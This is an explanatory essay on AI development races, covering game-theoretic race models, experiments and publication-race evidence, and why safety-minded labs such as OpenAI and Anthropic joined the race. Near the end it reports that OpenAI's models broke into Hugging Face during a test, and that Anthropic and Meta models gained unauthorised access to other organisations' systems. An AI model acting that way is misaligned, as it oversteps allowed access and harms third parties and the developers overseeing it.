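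With private information and a high µ, however, adding teams can lower the risk. At e = 0.5 and µ = 3, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 8% to 17%, but at µ = 4 it lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Each team takes less care when it has more rivals, but the winner is also more likely to be a strong team, and strong teams take more care than weak ones. The second effect outweighs the first once µ passes about 3.8. Armstrong and colleagues still doubted that anyone should split up existing teams, partly because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about one another's capabilities.

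The formulas apply only to two or more teams. A lone team has nobody to outrun, so it can take every possible precaution without losing anything. If n were 1, the no-information formula would wrongly give s = µ/e, which means that a team with µ = 0.5 and e = 1 would take only half of the possible precautions. Merging every team into one therefore removes the risk entirely in the model, but only because the model gives a lone team no other reason to hurry.

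### If luck helps decide who wins

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and a slightly weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first, so Emery-Xu and colleagues built a model in which the weaker of two states can win. If the states have scores a and b, the state with score a wins with probability exp(ma)/(exp(ma) + exp(mb)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the probability that the higher score wins approaches 100%, as in the 2013 model.

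More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because dropping a precaution improves a state's chances of winning by more. Even in these races, ignorance is never riskier than private information.

However, in an example with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was riskier than private information only when m was above 6. At lower m, luck plays a larger part, so two states that know they are close gain little by cutting corners and quickly become more careful. Under private information, a state that knows only that it is weak still expects to be well behind, so more luck changes its choice less.

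Publishing information about capabilities may make a race safer early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, but more dangerous near the end, when a little more effort reliably wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded hype can add to the danger by convincing states that a small gain in speed will decide the race.

They illustrate the effects of information with four cases from history.

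| | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private information | Low risk: South Africa's secret nuclear programme | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| Public information | High risk: the space race | Low risk: states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In the missile race, the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, it discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, when it had 40 itself. In the space race, the United States responded to public information. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States sped up its own delayed programme. Its first attempt to launch a satellite failed in December, and it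 succeeded in January.

These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they are weak evidence that it did. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked cases to fit the four boxes, and the cases differ in many ways besides what each side knew. South Africa, for instance, wasn't racing a close rival towards the same goal.

A large lead may not always make everyone safer. It does in the 2013 model, because a runner-up that is far behind gives up and can do no harm, but other models give different results. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile or not very capable holds back a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

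### Splitting an industry into more firms

In the 2013 model, each new team brings its own capability, so the total effort going into AGI grows with the number of teams. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead kept the industry's total resources fixed and split them among more firms. Each firm divides its share between speed and safety. They found that splitting the industry moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

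They also found that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns negative, but firms keep racing. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it might as well try to win.

Suppose that success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, and that every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe. Five equal firms are racing, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. The winner has a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 200, so even the winner expects to lose 20. But a firm that drops out while the others carry on expects to lose 80. If it stays in, it has a one-in-five chance of winning and expects to lose only 68. So all five race, although each would prefer that nobody built AGI.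 The 2013 model doesn't cover this situation, because no outcome in it is worse than 0 and the teams can't choose a world without AGI.

This may explain why some company leaders warn about AGI while they build it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. We can't tell from this whether a particular leader is sincere, because a firm that wanted rules to keep out smaller competitors could say the same things.

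The critical number also matters for policies that limit computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster, so limiting computing power could increase the risk.

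In a third model, danger also rises with the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. If the industry's total danger at a given level of research stays the same as laboratories are added, each one races harder. If each new laboratory brings its own danger instead, each may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

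Gan also distinguishes two reasons why laboratories go too fast. They are competing for the prize, and each bears only part of the harm that its speed may cause. In his main example, three racing laboratories have a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance would be 12% without the contest, and 6% if they all followed the common pace that was best for them jointly.

How much of the difference the contest explains depends on which cause one removes first. It can seem to explain nearly all of it, but the average over both orders is 65%. If the racing laboratories start with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 44%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these numbers don't estimate the real danger.

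In Gan's model, the contest disappears if every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately, because nobody can then get ahead. This is consistent with the 2013 result that public information can be dangerous, because teams in the 2013 model learn how capable their rivals are but can't copy them, while immediate publication in Gan's model gives them the capability itself. Real companies would publish late and keep some work to themselves, so they would still have a lead to protect.

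In all three models, more competitors usually mean more danger, but the models aren't independent evidence for this because most of the result follows from two assumptions they share. Each assumes that the winner gets a large prize and that going faster adds danger, either because it means fewer precautions or, in Gan's model, because it leaves less time to learn how to make AGI safe.

### How far the 2013 result depends on its assumptions

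Each team in the 2013 model chooses its level of safety only once. Real companies see what their rivals do and can slow down or speed up in response, as the two firms do in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). People may also behave differently from the perfectly calculating teams in a model, which is why researchers run laboratory games such as the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

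*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that the advantage of moving first can make firms release AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's trial. The 2013 model leaves out this reason to wait, because its race ends as soon as one team finishes.

The model also gives every team the same enmity, although some developers surely mind losing more than others. If two teams know each other's capabilities but have different enmities, then by the same reasoning as before, only the runner-up's enmity affects the result, because the runner-up decides whether to overtake. A leader with e = 0 would be happy for anyone to succeed, but if it leads by 0.3 and the runner-up has e = 1, it still takes only 0.3 of full precautions. It doesn't step aside, because the runner-up's system would be even more dangerous. So a developer can sincerely say that it races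 only because its rivals are worse, and still build a dangerous system.

Another assumption is that losing teams do no harm, but a team could cause a disaster while testing a system even if it never won. Emery-Xu and colleagues made safety depend on both sides' precautions and found that this made the race more dangerous. Each side gets only part of the benefit of its own care and can rely on the other's, so both take less. If both sides' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and nobody has information, each side takes only 55% as much care as when only the winner's precautions matter, provided that neither side was completely safe in that case.

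Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that a unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit. Some safety work also helps a team compete, which makes up for part of the lost speed. For instance, an AI that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell, and a company known for care may attract customers and staff more easily. If teams regain half the speed they give up, the effect is the same as doubling µ. With no information, two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 would then take complete precautions instead of half, and the risk would fall from 50% to zero.

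That example is optimistic because it assumes that every precaution brings the company the same return. A racing company would probably keep the precautions that customers value and drop the slow ones that nobody outside would notice. As Askell and colleagues pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, safety work can speed up development and still be neglected in a race to the bottom if spending the money on something else would speed it up more.

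In other industries, companies can profit from being careful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of drug companies, which must test a medicine extensively before they can sell it. Doctors and patients also strongly prefer medicines with a proven record, and insurers reward safety. AI companies face much weaker pressure to be safe, because few AI products need official approval, it is hard to hold anyone liable for the harm they do, and customers can't easily judge how safe they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that much of the harm from AI falls on people who aren't the company's customers, or appears late and is hard to trace to its source.

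A reputation for safety should therefore help most with small, frequent failures that customers can see. It helps less with the kind of disaster in the 2013 model, which happens once and leaves customers of a more careful supplier no better off. Customers would have to judge from earlier accidents which company was likely to cause it, and a company that had cut only its precautions against rare disasters might have had none.

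## Do people and research groups take less care when they race?

In the models, developers with close rivals take less care so that they can move faster, because they have an incentive to. Real people might not notice the incentive, or might be careful anyway out of pride or conscience. Researchers have tested whether people take less care when they race, using games played for money and the records of scientists who compete to publish first.

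### A race played for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the source of the Deadlock payoffs, reports how people played that game. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and paired them. Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against their partner's. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last.

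Whoever had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, on top of the points from each round. Tied players split the prize. A winner who had played unsafely could lose all their points. The chance of this was the share of rounds they had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had played half the rounds unsafely had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers always kept the points from their rounds.

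The table below gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules. The last column shows how often people played unsafely after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe round against a rival who is always safe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
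| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

If the rival stays safe, a player can win by half a step with a single unsafe round. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, that round raises the player's expected points from 59 to 99. But if both players are unsafe in every round, each can expect only 7 points.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They also expected unsafe play to depend on a person's general willingness to take risks, which they measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles. The results supported neither prediction.

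The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how people in the other two groups behaved. Its members played unsafely more often, and the difference was barely statistically significant. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, apparently by mistake.) However, 69% of this group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and they played months later. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

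### Copying a rival

After finding no support for their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. Results found this way are more tentative than those from tests planned in advance, because anyone who tries enough comparisons will find some patterns by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to play unsafely after their rival had. For a player who had just played safely and was roughly level with the rival, the odds of playing unsafely were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just done so (coefficients of 0.640 and 0.607 in the two fullest regressions). A player who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after a rival's unsafe move.

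The effect was weaker in the kind of regression the researchers had registered in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In that regression, the odds were only 1.3 times higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the stronger association may therefore come from differences between pairs rather than from players reacting to each other.

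If people do copy each other, the way a race begins matters a great deal, because two players who both start safely, or both start unsafely, will continue that way. People who played unsafely in the first round tended to do so later, although this result was only borderline significant once the analysis included the other factors.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safely, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of unsafe play by about a quarter in one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048). In the other, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafely, the estimates were slightly higher for those ahead doing so again. In the 2013 race model, a leader takes more care as its lead grows if everyone's capability is public. Players in this experiment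 could see each other's progress, but their behaviour gives that prediction little support.

A larger problem is that every participant competed against a rival for a prize, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, apart from the prize, and some people may have chosen it for that reason alone. A setback cost only the winner money, and nobody could lose more than a few pounds.

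### Races between language models and around a table

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game, in races with two to five players. Before interpreting any choices, they checked whether the models understood the game. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Giving the models correct arithmetic or relabelling the two choices could change how they played, even though the rules stayed the same.

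Models that played unsafely about equally often could still react differently to risk, to their opponents and to their position in the race. The effect of adding competitors also varied. Since a model's choices can depend on how the researchers label the options, this study provides little evidence about how companies would behave.

Role-playing exercises are more realistic than a choice between two buttons. In a game called Intelligence Rising, players act out the development of advanced AI, mostly describing their policies in their own words, and a facilitator decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons about AI races from the experience of three facilitators between September 2020 and July 2024. One of them, James Fox, had run 19 games.

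These lessons are very weak evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and helped write the paper, and they acknowledge that they push the story in particular directions. New facilitators come from the professional networks of existing ones, so they may well share the same expectations. A race in the game may end badly simply because the facilitator believes races end badly. The games can still be useful for finding possibilities that nobody had considered, but not for estimating how likely they are.

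### Scientists racing to publish

The closest evidence on real research groups comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Several laboratories may try to work out the same protein's structure, and the one that publishes first gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied whether this competition makes the work worse.

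Their explanation is similar to the one in the AGI models. Spending more time on a project improves the work but gives a rival more time to publish first. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), their earlier study of the same field, found that teams beaten to publication receive 21% fewer citations.

Suppose that two teams each have an even chance of finishing first, that they care only about citations, and that the second paper gets 79% as many citations as the first. One team could spend another month on checks, which would make its paper 1% more valuable but reduce its chance of winning to 40%. If it publishes now, its expected share of a winner's citations is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.79 = 0.895. If it waits, its lower chance of winning reduces that share to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.79 = 0.874, a drop of 2.3%. This loss is larger than the 1% gain from the checks, so the team should publish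 now, although it would do the checks if it had no rival. If the second paper got no citations, the lower chance of winning would reduce the team's expected citations by 20%.

Measuring quality is difficult in most sciences, because experts disagree about what makes a paper good. In structural biology, researchers must deposit their results in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank, which calculates or independently checks several measures of how detailed and accurate each structure is. Hill and Stein combined three of them into an index:

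- the resolution of the experimental data
- how well the proposed structure fits data that the researchers set aside while building it
- how many parts of the protein bend at unlikely angles.

They applied this index to 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein.

They measured competition by looking for cases where two teams had worked on nearly identical proteins at the same time. A case counted as a race only if the losing team had deposited its structure before the winner's became public. They also estimated how important each protein had looked in advance, by predicting its citations from facts such as its type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it.

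Hill and Stein then compared proteins near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th). The proteins near the top, which mattered more to other scientists, were in races about 10% of the time, compared with 6% for those near the bottom. Researchers typically took 1.8 years from collecting the data to depositing the structure, but they finished about two and a half months sooner for the top proteins than for the bottom ones. The structures of the top proteins were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

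### Competition or harder proteins?

Hill and Stein tested whether the gap in quality arises because important proteins are harder to solve. When they accounted for the size of each molecule, which strongly predicts quality, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. A somewhat smaller gap also remained when they compared structures produced under the same laboratory head, so it doesn't arise just because careless scientists choose important proteins.

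Their best test compares other researchers with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have much less reason to race, and only 19% of their structures appeared in a journal article, compared with 83% for other researchers. If important proteins are harder, these groups should also do lower-quality work on them.

Quality did fall, but by only about 0.26 standard deviations. Hill and Stein attribute the remaining 0.4 or so to competition. If quality follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.4 standard deviations would move a structure from the middle of the field to about the 34th percentile. On the least important proteins, where racing is less common, the two groups' work was about equally good.

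The true effect could be larger, because structural genomics groups may also care a little about being first. But it could also be smaller, because these groups had bigger teams and chose simpler proteins on average. The extra difficulty of an important protein may therefore have affected them less than it affected ordinary laboratories.

Directly comparing structures that were in a race with those that were not gives weaker support. Those in a race took about five months less, but their quality was not measurably lower. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the rivals they expect, and that only a few of their actual rivals appear in the archive. They therefore also compared human proteins with those of other species, which attract less competition. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their structures were completed two months faster and were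 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. This is evidence about racing only if competition is the only reason for the difference in quality, which is hard to establish.

They also ran an experiment, asking 309 structural biologists to imagine working on a project. They told some, chosen at random, that a rival team was very unlikely, and the rest that one was very likely. Those told a rival was unlikely expected to take 17 months to finish, and those told one was likely expected to take 11.

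However, the second group planned to do almost as much checking. Their score across a list of checks, from repeating key experiments to proofreading, was only 3.4% lower. The drop was larger, between 5% and 10%, for repeating the main experiment and for running extra ones. Most of the time saved may therefore have come from elsewhere, such as working longer hours or putting off other projects. In the 2013 race model, a team can go faster only by being less safe, but these answers suggest that real researchers have other ways to speed up.

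Hill and Stein asked scientists in several other fields the same questions and received 8,237 replies. In every field, competition made people expect to finish sooner, and in most fields it made them plan fewer checks. But fewer than one in ten of the scientists they contacted replied, and people may not like to admit that they would be less careful.

The structural biologists also believed that rivals were common. Those who imagined a project bound for a leading journal put the chance that another team was doing very similar work at 72%, and those who imagined a more ordinary project put it at 57%. These estimates may be accurate, since the archive's figures of 6% to 10% use a much narrower definition. If the estimates are too high, some scientists are rushing to beat rivals who don't exist. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that talk of an AI race could start a real one in the same way.

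### What it costs to repair hurried work

Other scientists' later structures of the same proteins closed about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and repeating the whole experiment, which typically costs $120,000, more than it would have cost the first team to work more slowly. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such repairs since the archive opened in 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion if they allow for more uncertainty in the cost of each repair.

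In the meantime, a poor structure may be of little use to people developing medicines. By one proposed standard, about 35% of the first structures from ordinary laboratories have too low a resolution for designing drugs, though racing accounts for only some of these.

### From hurried work to a dangerous AGI

Rivalry makes AGI dangerous only if it makes developers hurry and the hurry makes them drop precautions that would have prevented a disaster. The evidence that rivalry makes people hurry is good, since scientists in many fields said they would finish sooner when Hill and Stein told them to expect a rival. The evidence that rivalry also makes people do worse work is fairly good for structural biology, mainly because of the structural genomics groups. The evidence for a race to the bottom is only tentative and comes from how people responded to each other's unsafe choices in a game played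 for small sums.

It is hard to say whether the effect would be larger among AGI developers. The reward for being first could be far greater than some extra citations, which should make them hurry more. But people who build a disastrous AGI would probably suffer along with everyone else, whereas a biologist loses little by publishing a mediocre structure. Developers who believe the danger is real therefore have a reason to take care that the biologists lack.

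None of these studies tests whether hurried work leads to disaster. Whether it does depends on which precautions a hurried developer gives up. The biologists expected to cut back most on repeating and adding experiments, which are slow and expensive but the most likely to reveal a serious mistake. If AGI developers did the same, a small overall reduction in care could remove much of their protection. Other laboratories can also solve a protein's structure again when the first attempt is poor, but AGI developers might not get a second attempt after a disaster.

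## Why did companies founded for safety join the race?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had founders who thought that AGI could end in disaster. They set out to build it anyway, for similar reasons. They thought someone was going to build it, so it had better be someone careful. Each company that acted on this argument also became another rival for the next one to worry about.

### How OpenAI began

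Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. A year later Legg told the blogger Alexander Kruel that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered disease close behind. Hardly anyone else was seriously trying to build AGI, so DeepMind's founders couldn't justify their work by pointing to an existing race. Google bought the company in 2014, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* says DeepMind's success was probably one of the major reasons for OpenAI's founding.

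We know a lot about how OpenAI's founders reasoned because one of them, Elon Musk, later sued the company, and the case made many of their emails public. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a collection on the web forum LessWrong, begins with a May 2015 message to Musk from Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

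The founders hoped to do this without becoming just another competitor. Greg Brockman, who was helping to set up OpenAI, wanted it to enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely and talked about a win for humanity rather than for any one company. In its founding announcement that December, OpenAI said the world would need a leading research institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Some people responded in the same spirit. In *Inside OpenAI*, an early interview by the Future of Life Institute, a member of the group said that dozens of places had offered to help, some with computing power.

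But the rivalry started before the public had heard of OpenAI. On the morning OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone there large counteroffers "to try to kill it". The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. By February 2016, Musk was writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. He wanted OpenAI to work urgently and achieve something significant within six to nine months.

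In 2017 the founders realised that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power, according to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published with some of the emails. That July Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that it needed the best AI results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". Brockman proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project, though he wrote question marks in place of a date for the latter. The idea of OpenAI as a neutral group had lasted less than two years. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that OpenAI's first tax filings described it as trying to build AI "as part of a larger community". The filing for 2020 no longer included that sentence.

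The founders feared that a rival would control AGI alone, and they soon began to fear the same of one another. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the structure he wanted for the new company could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his worry that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, but saw no sense in trying to prevent that with a company in which Musk could do the same. Musk left the board in February 2018 and started his own AGI company, xAI, five years later.

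### How Anthropic began

Anthropic's founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI and announced their company in 2021. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that a safety company should build frontier models, meaning models about as capable as any that exist. It expected the most serious safety problems to appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers who worked on weaker models might never encounter them. Some safety methods, such as having two AIs debate so that a person can judge which is right, also work only on large models. The company admitted that the trade-off was difficult, because safety research on large models could also hasten the arrival of dangerous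 ones.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others. The constitution also acknowledges that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure.

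So Altman in 2015 and Anthropic in 2026 relied on nearly the same argument, which needs four premises:

- Someone will build AGI whether or not the new company joins in.
- The new company will be more careful than its rivals.
- It has to be at the frontier to have any influence.
- Its arrival won't speed up the others much.

### Would someone else build it anyway?

In his email, Altman doubted that anyone could stop AI altogether, and that is hard to dispute. A small nonprofit wouldn't have stopped Google by staying out of the field in 2015. But the argument for joining the race also depends on someone else otherwise building AGI about as soon and no more safely. If a new company brings AGI forward by five years, safety researchers have five fewer years to work, even if AGI was always going to arrive eventually.

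The premise also becomes more plausible each time someone acts on it. Altman could point to Google as the company that would build AGI without him. Six years later, Anthropic's founders could point to both Google and OpenAI, and some of them had helped make OpenAI a serious contender. Each new company can honestly say that the race began before it joined, so none of them feels responsible for it.

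People who want to build AGI also have a motive to believe this argument. One commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* suspected that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing in the world and think they can do it much better than anyone else, so they would have found something wrong with whoever was in the lead. This is speculation about motives and doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the other premises carefully.

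### Can a careful company stay at the frontier?

The 2013 race model shows how much care a newcomer would need. In its simplest version, with no information about capabilities, µ = 1 and e = 1, a third team that behaves like the other two raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%. Suppose instead that the newcomer commits to higher safety, and its rivals know this and choose their best response.

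Each rival again weighs a better chance of winning against a more dangerous system. With these values of µ and e, the benefit and the danger balance when a rival's safety equals its chance of winning. This gives the following results for different newcomers.

| Newcomer's safety | Newcomer's chance of winning | Each rival's safety | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No newcomer | – | 0.50 | 50% |
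| 0.33, like its rivals | 33% | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.38 | 59% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 0.45 | 51% |
| 1 | 4% | 0.48 | 50% |

The newcomer increases the risk unless its safety level is above about 0.98. Even a completely safe newcomer reduces the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because such a careful team almost never wins. If it cuts its precautions to win more often, its rivals cut theirs too.

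A real company might escape this trap by being more talented than its rivals or by finding precautions that barely slow it down. The model also assumes a team can reduce the danger only by winning, so it leaves out any influence the newcomer has on the others. Still, it shows that the second and third premises conflict, because a company can't assume it will keep up with its rivals while being much more careful than they are.

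Staying at the frontier also costs a lot, and investors want something in return. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's company Tesla, warned Musk that a for-profit OpenAI might attract investment but that the investors could push it in the wrong directions. In December 2018 Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions a year, immediately, "or forget it".

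Three months later, OpenAI set up a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit kept control of the board but, Gioino reports, only about a quarter of the shares.

The evidence on whether these companies have been more careful is mixed. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony from the trial of Musk's lawsuit in its *Sept. 2026 update* (2026). Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI nonprofit's safety committee, said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. But the update also describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026.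 OpenAI had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier and decided it didn't have to stop the test. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Good intentions didn't prevent these failures, but the argument for joining the race requires only that a less careful company would have done worse in the same position. Nobody can observe what such a company would have done, and Meta, which wasn't founded for safety, had a failure similar to Anthropic's.

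### Is the frontier the only place with influence?

OpenAI's 2018 charter says the organisation must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It gives no further reason. Anthropic's reason was that the worst problems appear only in the most capable systems. This was a strong reason in 2021, when outsiders could rarely study a model close to the best.

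The safety case for joining the race is weaker now. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so outsiders can often study a dangerous ability soon after it appears. Some outsiders also work inside the companies. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI on 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. These groups have some influence on a frontier developer without racing against it.

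A developer decides what to build and when to release it, while outside assessors depend on companies for access. Developing frontier AI therefore probably brings more influence than assessing it. But a company could have some influence without joining the race, so it has to weigh only the extra influence against the harm of adding a competitor.

### Does a new competitor speed up the others?

A newcomer can help its rivals directly by publishing its discoveries. In January 2016, someone whose name the court redacted warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its work openly might increase the danger to the world. Sutskever replied that the group would become less open as it got closer to AGI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Two years later, Karpathy argued that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete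 with Google but kept publishing, it "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy each advance and use it on a far larger scale.

Secrecy keeps rivals from learning from a newcomer, but they can still respond to it by paying more for staff, spending more on computers or releasing products sooner. The emails show OpenAI reacting to DeepMind in some of these ways, and DeepMind reportedly reacting to OpenAI. They don't show how much this sped up AGI research.

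Anthropic has made a sacrifice to avoid speeding up other developers. According to *Core Views on AI Safety*, it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It offered the model to users only after the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. A company can delay a release like this when its model would otherwise set a new standard, but it gives up customers and income each time.

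Anthropic no longer waits for others to catch up. It was the first of the three largest American developers to release a new model in November 2026. A leading developer pushes its rivals to catch up, so Anthropic's premise was much easier to believe when other companies led.

People have also used their experience building frontier AI at one company to start others. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, and an OpenAI co-founder started xAI. Founders deciding whether to start a careful company would have to take into account the competitors its own people may later create.

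### A race to the top

Anthropic's main reply to these objections is that a careful competitor can improve the whole field. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top". One company adopts a good practice, others copy it because customers, staff or the public start to expect it, and the first company then looks for something better. In his interview with Fridman, he cited interpretability research, which studies what happens inside an AI model. Anthropic invested in it when it had no commercial use, and other companies later built up their own teams.

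In the 2013 model, a third team that competes on equal terms reduces the risk only if its example raises every team's safety, including its own, from one third to above one half.

Some companies have followed Anthropic's lead in publishing safety policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the precautions it must take to the dangerous abilities it finds in its models. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But they may have been responding partly to the British government, which had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

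The embedded assessments are a more recent case. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman had promised to match it. OpenAI began letting evaluators in two months later. This is good evidence that one company's public commitment can lead another to make the same one, although OpenAI also had its own reasons to invite outsiders in after the Hugging Face attack.

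These examples don't show how far the process can go. Rivals can publish a policy or admit assessors without falling behind, but they may lose the lead if they hold back a finished model for six months. Copying is also voluntary, so a company can stop. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI published a second, narrower safety framework in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, and that it can face penalties under Californian law for breaking this one. If companies treat only the narrower document as binding, the law affects them more than a rival's example does.

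### The promise to step aside

OpenAI had another answer to the charge of racing. In its charter's assist clause, it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Altman had sent Musk a draft of the charter on 2 April 2018, a week before its planned release, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine".

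OpenAI took the clause seriously at first. In March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of the new for-profit company. It repeated that OpenAI was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors got little or nothing. Every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to the charter came before their financial stake.

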